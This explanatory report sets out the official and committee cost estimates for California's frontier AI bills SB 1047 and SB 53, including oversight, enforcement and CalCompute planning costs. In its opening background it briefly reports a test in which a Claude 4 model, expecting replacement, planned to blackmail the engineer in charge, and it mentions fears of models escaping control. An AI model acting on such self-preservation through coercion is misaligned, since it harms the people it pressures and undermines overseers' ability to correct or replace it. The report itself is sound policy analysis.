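# What California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53 were said to cost: official estimates, industry claims and later evidence

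## The two bills and how California estimates what a bill will cost

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills that address the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models could cause a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The formal title of SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Supporters and opponents argued over each bill's cost, which could mean what the state would spend to run the law, what AI companies would spend to obey it, or what the California economy would lose if companies slowed down or left. California's legislative process produces an official figure only for the effect on the state's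 finances.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, attributes most of the recent progress in AI to scaling, the use of ever more resources in training. Both bills accordingly use computing power to identify the models they cover. Some people fear that a frontier model could help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon, attack a power grid through its computers, or escape its developer's control. The committee's staff cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour. They also cited a test in which Anthropic's researchers led a Claude 4 model to expect that it would be replaced, and the model responded with a plan to blackmail the engineer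 in charge. The staff acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the danger of losing control of AI, partly because there is still little evidence.

### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to companies that further trained an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

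The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost test and instead sets duties by company size. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. The change matters as computing gets cheaper, because a model could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that model, but SB 53 does, with much lighter duties for small companies than for large ones.

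| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Before training: cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down fully, a written safety protocol. Before release: tests and safeguards, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable. From 2026: a yearly outside audit | Large developers: publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use. All frontier developers: publish a transparency report with each new model |
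| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat: up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then up to 30% for later violations. Damages and court orders also possible | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
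| Oversight body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models; the Attorney General enforces | No new board; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General enforces |
| CalCompute | A consortium plans a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds the work; plan due January 1, 2026 | The same, with the plan due January 1, 2027 |

Both bills protect whistleblowers. They differ most in how they deal with a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have banned its release, while SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it assesses and manages the danger, and requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The possible fines also differ. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and these limits rose with the cost of the model. The bills address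 harms of a similar scale. SB 1047 covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and SB 53 covers more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.

The duties of state agencies matter more to the state budget than those of developers. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to write regulations every year on the computing thresholds and audits, and to issue yearly safety guidance, all subject to the board's approval. SB 53 gives the state less to do. The Office of Emergency Services sets up channels for reports and reviews what developers send, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, and the Attorney General publishes a yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

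The main dates are these:

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- August 2024: Amendments remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulatory office, and leave the Board of Frontier Models.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: The Assembly and then the Senate pass the final text.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. He then convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts.
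- June 17, 2025: The working group publishes its final report.
- September 5, 2025: Legislators amend SB 53, an earlier version of which the Senate has passed 37–0.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53 after its final passage that month.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.

### How a bill gets its price

A bill in California goes first to policy committees, which debate whether it is a good idea, and then, if it affects state money, to the appropriations committee of each house. Under *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2025), which contains the joint rules of the two houses, a bill goes to the fiscal committees if it would appropriate money, cause substantial state spending, substantially raise or lower state revenue, or save substantial sums by cutting an existing state function. *Referral of Fiscal Bills in the California Legislature*, by the lobbyist Chris Micheli (2025), explains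 that the legislature's lawyers decide whether a bill meets this test. They marked SB 53 "Appropriation: NO" and "Fiscal Committee: YES", which means that the bill set aside no money but they expected it to affect the state's finances.

The agencies that would carry out the bill then estimate what it would cost them, usually from the number of people they would need to hire. Committee staff include these figures in a fiscal analysis, sometimes with rougher estimates of their own. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 2366 (Ávila Farías)* (2026), on a bill about the cost of living, is a typical example with both kinds of estimate. The state's privacy agency reported that it would need one economist, at $222,000 in one-time costs and $214,000 a year after that. Committee staff estimated the cost to all state agencies together as "likely in the millions to tens of millions of dollars".

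How thoroughly the staff check an agency's figure is disputed. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news outlet, examined four health bills that died in the appropriations committees in August 2024, the month SB 1047 passed. For one of them, a bill by Wiener, the Department of Managed Health Care had estimated a cost of $87.6 million a year by 2028 and a need for 340 new employees, in a department with a budget for 610. It did not explain how it reached either number. Former legislative insiders told the outlet that appropriations staff are supposed to vet such estimates independently, yet in all four cases the analyses only repeated what the administration had reported. The governor's Department of Finance could also check the estimates, but its spokesman said that it, too, relies mainly on the agencies.

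Mike Gatto, who once chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, told CalMatters that a greatly exaggerated estimate is generally "a big flashing light that the administration dislikes the bill". The administration called it outrageous to suggest that anyone had inflated the numbers. Michael Genest, a former state finance director, reviewed the four estimates at CalMatters' request. He said two seemed out of line. He could imagine high costs for the other two bills, including Wiener's, but could not judge the figures without more detail. None of the four bills concerned AI, so the episode is not evidence that anyone padded the figures for SB 1047 or SB 53, but it is a good reason to check how an agency calculated any figure it supplied.

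Each appropriations committee puts bills that would cost more than a small sum on its suspense file, a list of bills it holds until it can decide on them together. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for both 2021–22 and 2025–26, a bill goes there if it would cost the General Fund $50,000 or more in any one year, or a special fund $150,000 or more. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* generally set the threshold at $150,000 from any fund. The cost of the privacy agency's single economist would have exceeded either committee's threshold, so a place on the suspense file tells us very little about how expensive a bill is. At one hearing in August 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), all but three of the 285 measures on the agenda were headed for the file.

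The committee later goes through the file at a single hearing. It can pass a bill, pass it with amendments or hold it, which normally kills it. *Four Actions by the Appropriations Committees on Suspense Measures* (Micheli, 2023) describes a newer option, keeping the bill for the second year of the session. The committees explain little about their decisions, which depend partly on the state of the budget. In May 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, the Assembly committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, said it was not a year for "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments" (CalMatters, 2025).

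An estimate applies to one version of a bill, so amendments can make it out of date. When the Senate committee amended a charter school bill in August 2025, its staff issued an addendum with revised costs (California Legislature, 2025). A figure for SB 1047 from before August 2024 may include the cost of an office that the final text did not create.

The General Fund is the state's main account, funded mostly by taxes. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, divides nearly all General Fund spending into aid to local bodies and "state operations", which includes the staff of oversight bodies. Special funds hold money for particular purposes, often from fees or fines. Fines under SB 1047 would have gone into a special fund, but they would not have lowered the bill's official cost estimate, because the Senate committee's rules count costs "notwithstanding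 any offsetting revenues".

A cost pressure is possible future state spending that a bill encourages but does not require. The Senate committee's rules count cost pressures as part of a bill's fiscal impact, just as they do direct costs. In the California Legislature's *AB 766 (Sharp-Collins)*, several agencies reported that they could absorb the bill's cost, but the committee's staff warned of "significant new cost pressures" that might raise licence fees. Cost pressures can be far larger than a bill's direct costs. CalCompute is the clearest example among the AI provisions, because a plan for a public computing cluster creates an expectation that someone will pay to build it.

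The CalCompute sections of both bills were to become "operative only upon an appropriation". Such a section becomes law but has no effect until the legislature provides money for it, so a governor can sign the bill without committing the state to the expense. Neither bill estimated the cost of the cluster. The consortium's report was to include an analysis of the cost of building and maintaining it.

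### What a fiscal analysis leaves out

Anna Caballero, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, opened the August 2025 hearing by telling witnesses that the committee looks at "what is it going to cost the state to implement" and asking them to leave policy aside. The *Legislative Update* from the California State Association of Counties (CSAC) notes that CSAC raises county costs itself because committee staff concentrate on the state's costs.

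The fiscal analyses exclude private costs, such as the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have made developers pay for. They also exclude effects on jobs, investment and the pace of research. The committees do count lost state revenue, so if AI companies left California, the lost taxes could in principle appear in an analysis, but the wider loss to the economy would not. The analyses leave out benefits too. If either bill prevented an attack that would have done $1 billion in damage, its fiscal analysis would not count the saving, except perhaps for any part of the damage the state would have had to pay for.

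A cost-benefit study would cover all of these, and California requires something close to one for regulations rather than bills. According to the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations*, an agency must carry out a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment when it proposes a regulation with an estimated economic impact of more than $50 million. A 2017 report by the Legislative Analyst's Office explains that after the legislature passes a law, the agency works out the details and at that stage must analyse the benefits and adverse economic effects of its options. A 2026 staff analysis from the California Legislature put the number of these major regulations at generally fewer than a dozen a year.

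There appears to be no equivalent duty for bills. The joint rule that sends a bill to the fiscal committees considers only state money, and neither appropriations committee's rules call for a study of wider costs and benefits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 196* (2011) would have required the Legislative Analyst to prepare a benefit-cost analysis of any bill that might cost the California economy more than $50 million in a year, which would have been unnecessary if the law already demanded one. Fifteen years later, the Assembly committee's staff still described the Analyst's core work as the state budget and ballot initiatives. Another 2026 bill, which CalChamber's *State Lawmakers to Consider Cost Cutter Bill* (2026) promoted on behalf of business, proposed independent estimates only of how new proposals would affect utility bills. No official document states that a bill needs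 no cost-benefit study, but it is safe to infer from the rules and the reform proposals that SB 1047 and SB 53 needed none.

SB 1047 might have led to a formal economic assessment later, because the yearly regulations it called for would have needed one if the agency had estimated their impact at more than $50 million. SB 53 is less likely to lead to one. The only regulations it expressly provides for are optional ones that let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

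## Official estimates of oversight and enforcement costs

California's Government Operations Agency expected SB 1047's new regulatory bodies to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, and the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on SB 53. These are the main official estimates of oversight costs under the two bills, but both are for versions that the legislature later amended. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 and gave part of the Department of Justice's work under SB 53 to another agency. The Senate's staff analyses still contained the old figures when the Senate took its final vote on each bill.

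### What agencies expected SB 1047 to cost

SB 1047's effect on the budget attracted little attention at first. According to CalMatters' transcript of the Senate Appropriations Committee's hearing on May 6, 2024, the agenda had 99 measures. Wiener chose not to present the bill, one lobbyist spoke in favor, and nobody spoke against. The chair sent the bill to the suspense file without anyone mentioning what it would cost. The state Department of Finance had told the committee that it had no file on any of the day's bills, so the governor's budget staff offered no view. Ten days after the hearing, the committee passed the bill with amendments by 5–0, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024).

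Committee staff wrote cost estimates. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the legislature's documents on the bill, contains the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of August 7 and several later analyses for floor votes in each house. It also includes a summary by Senate floor staff of the Senate committee's figures from May. The table lists the estimates for everything except CalCompute.

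| Who would bear the cost | Senate committee, May 2024 | Assembly committee, August 7, 2024 | Assembly floor analyses, after the August 19 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge of the Division and the board | "Significant" one-time and ongoing costs, no amount given | $5 million to $10 million a year | No Division; unknown but potentially significant for the board and regulations |
| Department of Justice | No line in the summary | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year | Unknown but potentially significant |
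| Labor Commissioner | No line in the summary | Unknown but potentially significant | Unknown |
| Courts | Unknown cost pressure | Unknown; depends on the number and length of cases | The same |
| Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts | Minor | Minor, for reviewing model jury instructions | No line |
| Counties | Potentially hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for jail | No line | No line |

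The May estimate is the least informative because it does not separate the Frontier Model Division's costs from those of the rest of the bill. At that time, the bill placed the Division inside the Department of Technology, which was also to create CalCompute, and the department reported significant costs for the bill as a whole. The Senate committee's staff also warned that many of that session's AI bills would require duplicate work and could lead to inconsistent recommendations to the legislature.

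The county figure came from a criminal penalty. Developers would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying, which widened an existing felony, and the staff expected counties to pay for more people in jail. Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year looks high. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the yearly certification, and Wiener said the bill's requirements applied to "a very small handful" of developers. Counties would have faced costs that high only if courts had regularly jailed senior executives of AI companies.

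By August the bill had moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, under the Board of Frontier Models. The agency reported that the two bodies together would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The Assembly committee's staff repeated this range without giving the number of employees or any other breakdown. They did give the number of new positions and the cost of consultants for CalCompute, so the agency probably supplied nothing more detailed for the two bodies.

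The Division's duties give some idea of what the money would have bought. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes, the Division would have:

- reviewed the certifications that developers sent in each year and advised the Attorney General on possible violations
- set up a process for accrediting the outside auditors whom developers had to hire
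- published anonymized safety reports, and guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency
- appointed an advisory committee on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify
- drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill
- issued regulations every year, starting by January 2027, to update the definition of a covered model.

Most of this work requires experts, whom the state would have struggled to hire. The Department of Technology told the Assembly committee that private employers often pay people with generative AI skills two or three times as much as the public sector does, and can add bonuses and stock. The committee's staff expected the Government Operations Agency to have the same difficulty, and warned of "additional cost pressures" beyond the agency's estimate. If the agency had budgeted for ordinary state salaries, the true cost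 could have exceeded $10 million, but this is hard to judge without a breakdown of the estimate.

Without a breakdown, it is also unclear whether the agency exaggerated. An estimate of $5 million to $10 million is not obviously unreasonable for an expert office with these duties, and nothing in the legislature's documents suggests that anyone disputed it. Exaggeration would fit Mike Gatto's remark that a greatly exaggerated estimate signals the administration's dislike of a bill, since the Government Operations Agency belongs to the governor's administration and Newsom vetoed the bill seven weeks after the hearing.

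Staff wrote that the Department of Justice's costs would depend on the number of violations, the number of lawsuits and the work each lawsuit required. They still gave a rough range for the department, but none for the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law and would have handled whistleblower complaints.

Court costs were uncertain for the same reason. California does not fund its courts according to their workload, so extra lawsuits would not automatically have increased spending. They would have put pressure on the Trial Court Trust Fund, which pays for the trial courts, and the legislature may later have had to add money from the General Fund. The 2024–25 budget already included $37.3 million a year for the trust fund to make up for falling revenue.

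The Assembly committee's staff ended their estimate by noting that the General Fund faced a structural deficit, a lasting gap between spending and revenue, of tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. An office costing $10 million a year would have added very little to that gap, but it would have been a permanent new expense while the legislature was looking for savings.

### The planned fees, and what removing the Division did

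Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have made developers pay for the Frontier Model Division through fees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that these fees, including one for each certification, were to be high enough to cover the reasonable costs of the Division's work. The money would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund and would have been available only when the legislature appropriated it.

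The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff recorded the whole $5 million to $10 million as a General Fund cost. They noted that private donations might offset part of the cost of CalCompute, but did not mention that these fees might offset the cost of the Division. The figure is therefore an estimate of what the Division and the board would have spent, and the bill could have cost taxpayers much less.

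Fees would not have covered all costs at first. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that models above the bill's threshold did "not yet publicly exist". The state would have had to set up the Division before many developers had anything to certify, presumably with General Fund money. After that, each developer's cost would have depended on how many shared the total. For example, five developers splitting the full $5 million to $10 million would have paid $1 million to $2 million each per year, or 1 to 2 percent of the $100 million minimum training cost for a new covered model.

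The amendments of August 19, 2024 removed the Division, its fees and its fund. They also removed the penalty of perjury, which was the reason for the counties' jail costs. Two existing bodies would take over much of the Division's work: the Government Operations Agency would handle the regulations and guidance, and the Attorney General would handle developers' statements of compliance and incident reports. The board remained but grew from five members in the June version to nine.

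Staff gave no new estimate for the remaining provisions, describing the cost of the board and the regulations as "unknown but potentially significant" in the Assembly floor analyses of the August 19 and August 22 versions, which CalMatters reproduces. Those analyses also omit the Department of Justice's earlier rough range, although the department would have had more to do under these versions. None of the analyses includes an official figure for the board alone, so there is none for the oversight system in the bill that reached the governor.

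Total state spending on oversight would probably have fallen, because the state would not have had to staff a separate office or accredit auditors. But taxpayers could still have paid more through the General Fund. Developers' fees would have covered most or all of the Division's costs once it was running, and the final text gave no such fees to the agencies that took over its work. The size of any increase would have depended on the cost of the board and the regulations, which nobody estimated.

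On August 28, the night before the Senate's final vote, Senate floor staff prepared an analysis that repeated the estimates from both appropriations committees. Its "fiscal effect" section still listed $5 million to $10 million a year for the Division and jail costs for a crime, although both had been removed from the bill. It also included the cost of reviewing jury instructions that would no longer be written. An updated version from October, after the veto, contains the same lines. The estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year therefore applies to an earlier version of the bill, not the one Newsom vetoed.

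### What the Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53

SB 53 created no regulator, so most of its oversight cost fell on existing agencies. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the fiscal analysis for an August 20 hearing, covers the bill's July 17 version. That version gave nearly all the oversight work to the Attorney General, whose Department of Justice would have set up a channel for incident reports, reviewed the reports, investigated and sued developers, and reported each year to the governor and the legislature.

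The department expected this to cost about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million in each later year. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section: attorneys, analysts, information technology specialists and legal secretaries. The first-year figure is probably lower because California's fiscal year starts in July and SB 53 was due to take effect in January, so the department would have needed to pay for only about half a year of work, plus setup costs.

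The Department of Justice's estimate of $2 million for eight positions and consultants is easier to check than the one for the Frontier Model Division. Excluding the consultants, it comes to less than $250,000 per position. That looks ordinary for professional staff, since the one economist the state's privacy agency wanted for a 2026 bill would have cost $214,000 a year. It is harder to say whether the work needed eight people, because the department did not know how many incidents developers would report, and a law that covers only a few companies might produce very few.

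At the same $250,000 per position, the $5 million to $10 million for SB 1047's Division and board would have paid for 20 to 40 people. This comparison is rough because AI experts may cost more than attorneys and analysts, but it suggests that SB 53 required a much smaller operation.

The SB 53 estimate also helps fill the gap in the estimates for SB 1047. After the August 2024 amendments, SB 1047 would have had the Attorney General receive compliance statements and incident reports and enforce the law. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the Department of Justice similar duties, so around $2 million a year is a reasonable guess for the department's costs under SB 1047's final text. The board and the regulations would have cost extra.

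The department told the committee that it could not absorb the cost and could carry out the bill only if the legislature gave it more money. Agencies have an obvious interest in saying this, but SB 53 contained no appropriation, so by the department's account nobody would be available to do the work unless the legislature funded it separately.

The analysis contains two more lines on enforcement, both much vaguer:

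- **Labor Commissioner.** Staff described the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections as unknown but potentially significant. It would depend on the number of violations and the work in each case. The July version did not clearly specify which agency would enforce these protections, so staff also warned that some of the cost might fall on the Department of Justice. The two warnings partly concern the same cases.
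- **Courts.** Staff estimated that it generally costs about $1,000 to run a courtroom for an hour. They did not guess how many hours SB 53 would require. A trial that took 100 hours of court time would cost about $100,000, compared with the $82 million a year that the 2025–26 budget gave the Trial Court Trust Fund from the General Fund for court operations.

Excluding the remaining lines, which concern CalCompute, the only firm yearly figure for SB 53 was the Department of Justice's $2 million, which the committee's staff rounded to "the low millions of dollars annually". Fines could have offset some of the cost, since the July version allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but staff did not count on any.

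### How the September 2025 amendments made the estimate out of date

On September 5, sixteen days after the hearing, the legislature amended SB 53 and moved much of the work for which the Department of Justice had estimated costs.

| Task | July 17 version, used for the estimate | September 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and review reports of critical safety incidents | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
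| Receive summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No agency; developers publish the assessments | Office of Emergency Services |
| Keep the definitions up to date | Attorney General may change the definition of a large developer by regulation | Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes |
| Receive summaries of outside audits | Attorney General, from 2030 | None; the audit requirement is gone |
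| Write yearly reports | Attorney General, on incidents, whistleblowers and audits | Office of Emergency Services on incidents; Attorney General on whistleblowers |
| Sue developers that break the law | Attorney General; penalties up to $10 million | Attorney General; penalties up to $1 million per violation |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which senators had for their final vote, correctly describes the new division of labor in its summary. Its "fiscal effect" section, however, repeats the August figures unchanged. It lists $2 million a year for the Department of Justice to set up reporting channels and review incident reports, although the Office of Emergency Services would now do that work. It includes no cost for that office or the Department of Technology. Elsewhere in the document, a statement from Wiener's office still said developers would report incidents to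 the Attorney General.

The $2 million estimate is therefore probably too high for the Department of Justice, and it leaves out what the other two agencies must spend. The department had not estimated the cost of each task separately, so the cost of the tasks it lost can't be subtracted. It kept the investigations and lawsuits, which need attorneys, while much of the routine processing of reports went elsewhere.

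For the state as a whole, the errors partly cancel out, because most of the work only moved from one agency to another. The amendments lowered the cost by dropping the audits and the Attorney General's regulations. But they added the yearly review of definitions and the summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must send every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Dividing the work among three agencies may also have raised the cost, because each needs some staff who understand frontier AI. A total in the low millions of dollars a year remains plausible, but no official estimate for the final text supports it. It is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services or the Department of Technology later worked out its own costs.

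The 2025–26 budget was already in place when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations heard the bill in August 2025, so any new money for the law's first six months would have required a later change to that budget. Agencies without new money would have had to use existing staff.

The Office of Emergency Services is better placed than most agencies to do that. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave the office 1,914 positions and $3 billion, most of it federal money but $483.9 million of it from the General Fund. Even if SB 53 cost the office the full $2 million that the Department of Justice had expected to spend, that would be about 0.4 percent of its General Fund money. The office also already oversees the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which has staff who deal with related threats. These totals do not show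 whether the office received anything specifically for SB 53 or whether the Department of Justice got the eight positions it had asked for.

### A proposed AI commission costing tens of millions of dollars

A January 2026 estimate gives an idea of what a much more powerful regulator might cost. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the Director of Finance, the governor's chief budget official, jointly reviewed a proposed ballot measure on frontier AI companies. California lets citizens propose laws directly to voters, and the Office and the Director estimate the fiscal effects of each proposal.

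The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven members, an executive director and its own staff. The commission would have registered frontier AI companies, reviewed their plans for protecting the public, and decided each year whether to certify them. In limited circumstances, it could have delayed a company's plans to make its AI more capable. It could also have issued emergency orders, carried out audits and fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue.

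The officials estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, several times what the Government Operations Agency had expected for SB 1047's Division and board. The higher estimate is unsurprising because the commission would have had to judge each company's plans and defend its decisions in court, while the Division would have reviewed certifications that developers wrote themselves.

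Companies would have paid for nearly all of it through registration fees, yearly assessments and penalties. The assessments could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue or, in some cases, would depend on its spending on AI research and development in the state. At the full rate, raising $20 million a year would require companies with a combined $4 billion in California revenue. The measure also addressed the start-up problem that SB 1047's fees would have faced. If registration fees couldn't cover the commission's launch, the state could lend it up to $10 million from the General Fund, which the commission would have to repay with interest within three years of the first assessments.

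The ballot measure and the early version of SB 1047 charged the cost of oversight mainly to AI companies, while SB 53 and the final version of SB 1047 left it to taxpayers, apart from any fines. A larger official estimate therefore does not always mean a larger burden on the state budget.

The Legislative Analyst's Office and the Director of Finance also considered the measure's effect on tax revenue, which committee staff had left out of their estimates for SB 1047 and SB 53. They wrote that companies might change their research or investment in California because of the new rules, which would affect state and local taxes if profits or employment changed. They called this effect "uncertain" and did not estimate its size or predict that it would happen. They gave several reasons for caution about the whole estimate, including that nobody knew how many companies the measure would cover, how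 the commission would use its powers, or how companies would respond.

The ballot measure would have given the state far more power over AI companies than SB 53 does or SB 1047 would have. The state's fiscal experts could not say whether companies would respond to the measure by investing less in California, so an exact figure for the economic damage from either bill needs strong evidence.

### A break-even example

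Fiscal analyses leave out benefits, but even without knowing how well a law works, one can weigh its cost by calculating how much harm it would have to prevent to pay for itself. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose that SB 53 costs the state $2 million a year, the Department of Justice's figure, and that the harm in question is a single event causing $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The law breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that event by

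$2 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

For example, if the probability were 1 percent a year without the law, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If the law reduced the probability to 0.8 percent, the expected damage would fall to $8 million, and the $2 million saved would equal the cost.

A reduction of 0.2 percentage points is large or small depending on how likely the event would be without the law. If the probability is 1 percent a year, the law must prevent one such event in five to break even. If it is 0.1 percent, the law cannot break even on this event alone, because eliminating the risk would save only $1 million a year. People who disagree about the danger of frontier AI can therefore accept the same cost estimate and reach opposite conclusions about the law.

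The sum leaves out what developers spend to comply, any slowdown in AI research, and the state costs that staff called unknown. Every additional $1 million a year raises the break-even point by 0.1 percentage points. If these costs added $18 million a year and brought the total to $20 million, the law would have to lower the event's probability by 2 percentage points to break even, which is impossible if the event was only 1 percent likely.

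The calculation also leaves out benefits. A billion dollars is the bottom of the range, and a $10 billion disaster would lower the break-even point to 0.02 percentage points. The calculation doesn't count deaths or injuries, which SB 53 is also meant to prevent, or smaller harms that better safety practices might prevent. It also omits the value of incident reports to legislators later deciding whether stricter rules are necessary.

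California taxpayers pay the $2 million, but an AI-assisted attack could cause damage anywhere. To justify that cost, a legislator who counted only savings to the state budget would need the law to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by much more than one who counted every victim. The official estimates don't include the probability of a catastrophe or how much the law would lower it, so they can't be used to determine whether SB 53 passes this test.

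## Official estimates for the CalCompute computing cluster

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 53, would cost $2.5 million. The official analysis of SB 53 gives no figure for building the cluster. By December 2026 the state had apparently not funded even the planning, and an independent group was writing a plan instead.

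A computing cluster is many computers linked so that they can work on one job together. Clusters for AI use specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. A cloud cluster lets people run programs over the internet on machines that someone else owns and maintains, a service that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell. In a public cluster, the state or a university owns the machines, decides who may use them, and can charge little or nothing.

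### Who would benefit

Supporters of CalCompute argue that academics can no longer afford to study the most advanced AI. In its analysis of an early version of SB 53, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted a *Washington Post* report that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs for all its work, while Meta aimed to acquire 350,000. According to the same report, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academia produced three. The GPU comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it compares one research group, not a whole university, with one of the world's largest technology companies. But even a hundred such groups would have had only 6,800 GPUs.

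Startups are the other main group of intended users. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, argued in *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) that CalCompute would help entrepreneurs and researchers who would otherwise be shut out by the big cloud companies' control of computing. CalCompute, a nonprofit named after the project, argues that public agencies and small institutions could also use the public machines to handle health and student records without negotiating expensive contracts with private vendors.

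Cheap computing for a startup is partly a subsidy, since the state or a donor must pay what the company saves. California as a whole gains only if the cluster leads to research or products that would not otherwise have existed, or if the state can supply computing for less than the commercial price. Supporters did not estimate either gain in their statements.

Economic Security California Action also overstated what SB 53 did by describing it as "creating CalCompute". The bill provides only for a plan for the cluster. Comparing the benefits of a working cluster with the $2.5 million planning estimate therefore leaves out nearly all of the cluster's cost.

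### How the bills replaced a cluster with a plan

Early versions of SB 1047 required the Department of Technology to commission consultants to create CalCompute, a state-owned cloud platform. Later versions required only that a consortium write a framework for such a platform, and SB 53 took the same approach.

SB 53's CalCompute section places a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The head of the agency appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium must try to have CalCompute established within the University of California. It dissolves once the agency has sent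 its report to the legislature, due by January 1, 2027.

The report must cover seven subjects:

- the computing infrastructure that California already has, whether public, private or nonprofit
- what CalCompute would cost the state to build and maintain, and who might pay
- how to govern and operate it
- who may use it, and how to choose among projects
- the state's technology workforce
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with outside organizations
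- how to give priority to existing public employees.

The section does not specify the size of the cluster, but it requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform". The state could not meet that requirement by buying time on a commercial cloud for its researchers, so it would have to pay for machines before anyone used them.

Once the work was handed to a consortium, fiscal staff had to count the cost of writing a framework, which is that of a report, instead of the large capital cost of creating a cluster. The cluster itself became a cost pressure, which staff could describe as "unknown". This lowers the bill's official cost without making the project its supporters hope for any cheaper. There is a reasonable case for writing the framework first, since nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a cluster before deciding how large it should be and who will use it.

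The 2024 analyses of SB 1047 covered CalCompute only briefly. The Senate committee's May figures include no separate amount for it. In August, the Assembly committee's staff estimated its cost separately, counting new staff and consultants.

### The estimates for SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations gave more detail in its August 2025 analysis of SB 53. All the costs below would fall on the General Fund.

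| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up and running the consortium and writing the report, according to the Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million in total |
| The same work, according to the committee's staff | Possibly high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars |
| Consortium members' expenses | Thousands to low tens of thousands of dollars |
| Operating CalCompute, if it is within the University of California | Unknown but potentially significant; private donations may offset some of it |
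| Building CalCompute | No estimate |

The agency's $2.5 million estimate covered expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. The agency could not break the figure down. It expected to use contract workers because the bill left little time.

The committee's staff gave a range that includes the agency's $2.5 million estimate but starts below $1 million, so they evidently thought the work might cost less than half of that estimate. They did not explain the lower figure, and without a breakdown from the agency they could not check its estimate line by line.

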